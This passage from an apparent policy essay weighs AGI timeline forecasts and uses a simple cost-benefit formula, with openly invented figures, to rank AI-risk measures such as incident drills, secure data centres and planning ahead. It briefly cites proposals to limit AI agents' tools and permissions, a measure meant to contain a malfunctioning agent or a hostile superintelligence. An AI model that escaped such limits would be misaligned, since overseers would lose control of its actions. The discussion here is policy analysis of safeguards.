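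These are well-known failures, so they make forecasters look worse than they are. A fairer test would record many forecasts in advance and score them all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of this kind, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question asked how likely a major government was to restrict the release of an AI model. The United States restricted two models on 12 June, two days after the survey closed.

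The record still suggests that officials should expect test results to arrive earlier than forecast and useful products to arrive later. The officials' survey defined AGI as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain, so the first kind of error would make its median date of 2032 too late, and the second would make it too early. Beall's forecast is easier to check. In May 2025 Beall thought that perhaps 1,000 days remained before the decisive moment, a period that ends in February 2028 and is more than half over.

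### Measures worth taking under either view

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree on what to do first. Let p be the chance that it arrives within five years, c the cost of a measure, N the harm it prevents if AGI is near, and F the harm it prevents if AGI is far off. The measure is worth its cost when p exceeds

(c − F) / (N − F)

The table uses invented figures, all in the same units, to show how the calculation works.

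| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented if AGI is far off | Harm prevented if AGI is near | Worth its cost if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching and tested backups | 10 | 15 | 60 | 0% |
| Incident reporting and drills | 1 | 0.5 | 40 | 1% |
| Reserve of cleared experts | 5 | 3 | 50 | 4% |
| Data centres that can resist top state attackers | 100 | 10 | 400 | 23% |
| One government-run AGI project | 300 | 0 | 500 | 60% |

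On these figures, a sceptic who puts p at 5 per cent and an enthusiast who puts it at 50 per cent would both choose the first three measures. They would disagree about the data centres, and both would reject the government project. The costs should include side effects, so someone who worries a lot about concentrated power would put the cost of a single project far above 300. On these assumptions, no value of p would justify a cost above 500.

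Several existing proposals are inexpensive and would help however AI develops. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend limiting where AI systems operate, which tools they can use and what they may do without permission. These limits would contain a malfunctioning customer-service agent as well as a hostile superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor support similar restrictions. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to fund a part-time reserve of technologists and to establish CAISI in statute, which would protect it from political turnover.

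Officials can also plan an expensive measure cheaply now and decide later whether to carry it out. Suppose the designs and permits for the secure data centres cost 5, and a clear warning comes early enough to build them half the time. If AGI is near, the plan leads half the time to spending 100 and preventing 400 units of harm, so its average value is 150 before the cost of planning. Planning is then worth its cost if p is above about 3 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for building the centres immediately. The officials surveyed were divided on whether there would be reliable warning signs, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical.

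The sceptic still worries that having a plan for a drastic measure makes officials more willing to take it. Congress could reduce this danger by publishing the conditions that would activate the plan and by making the plan expire after a year unless lawmakers renewed it.
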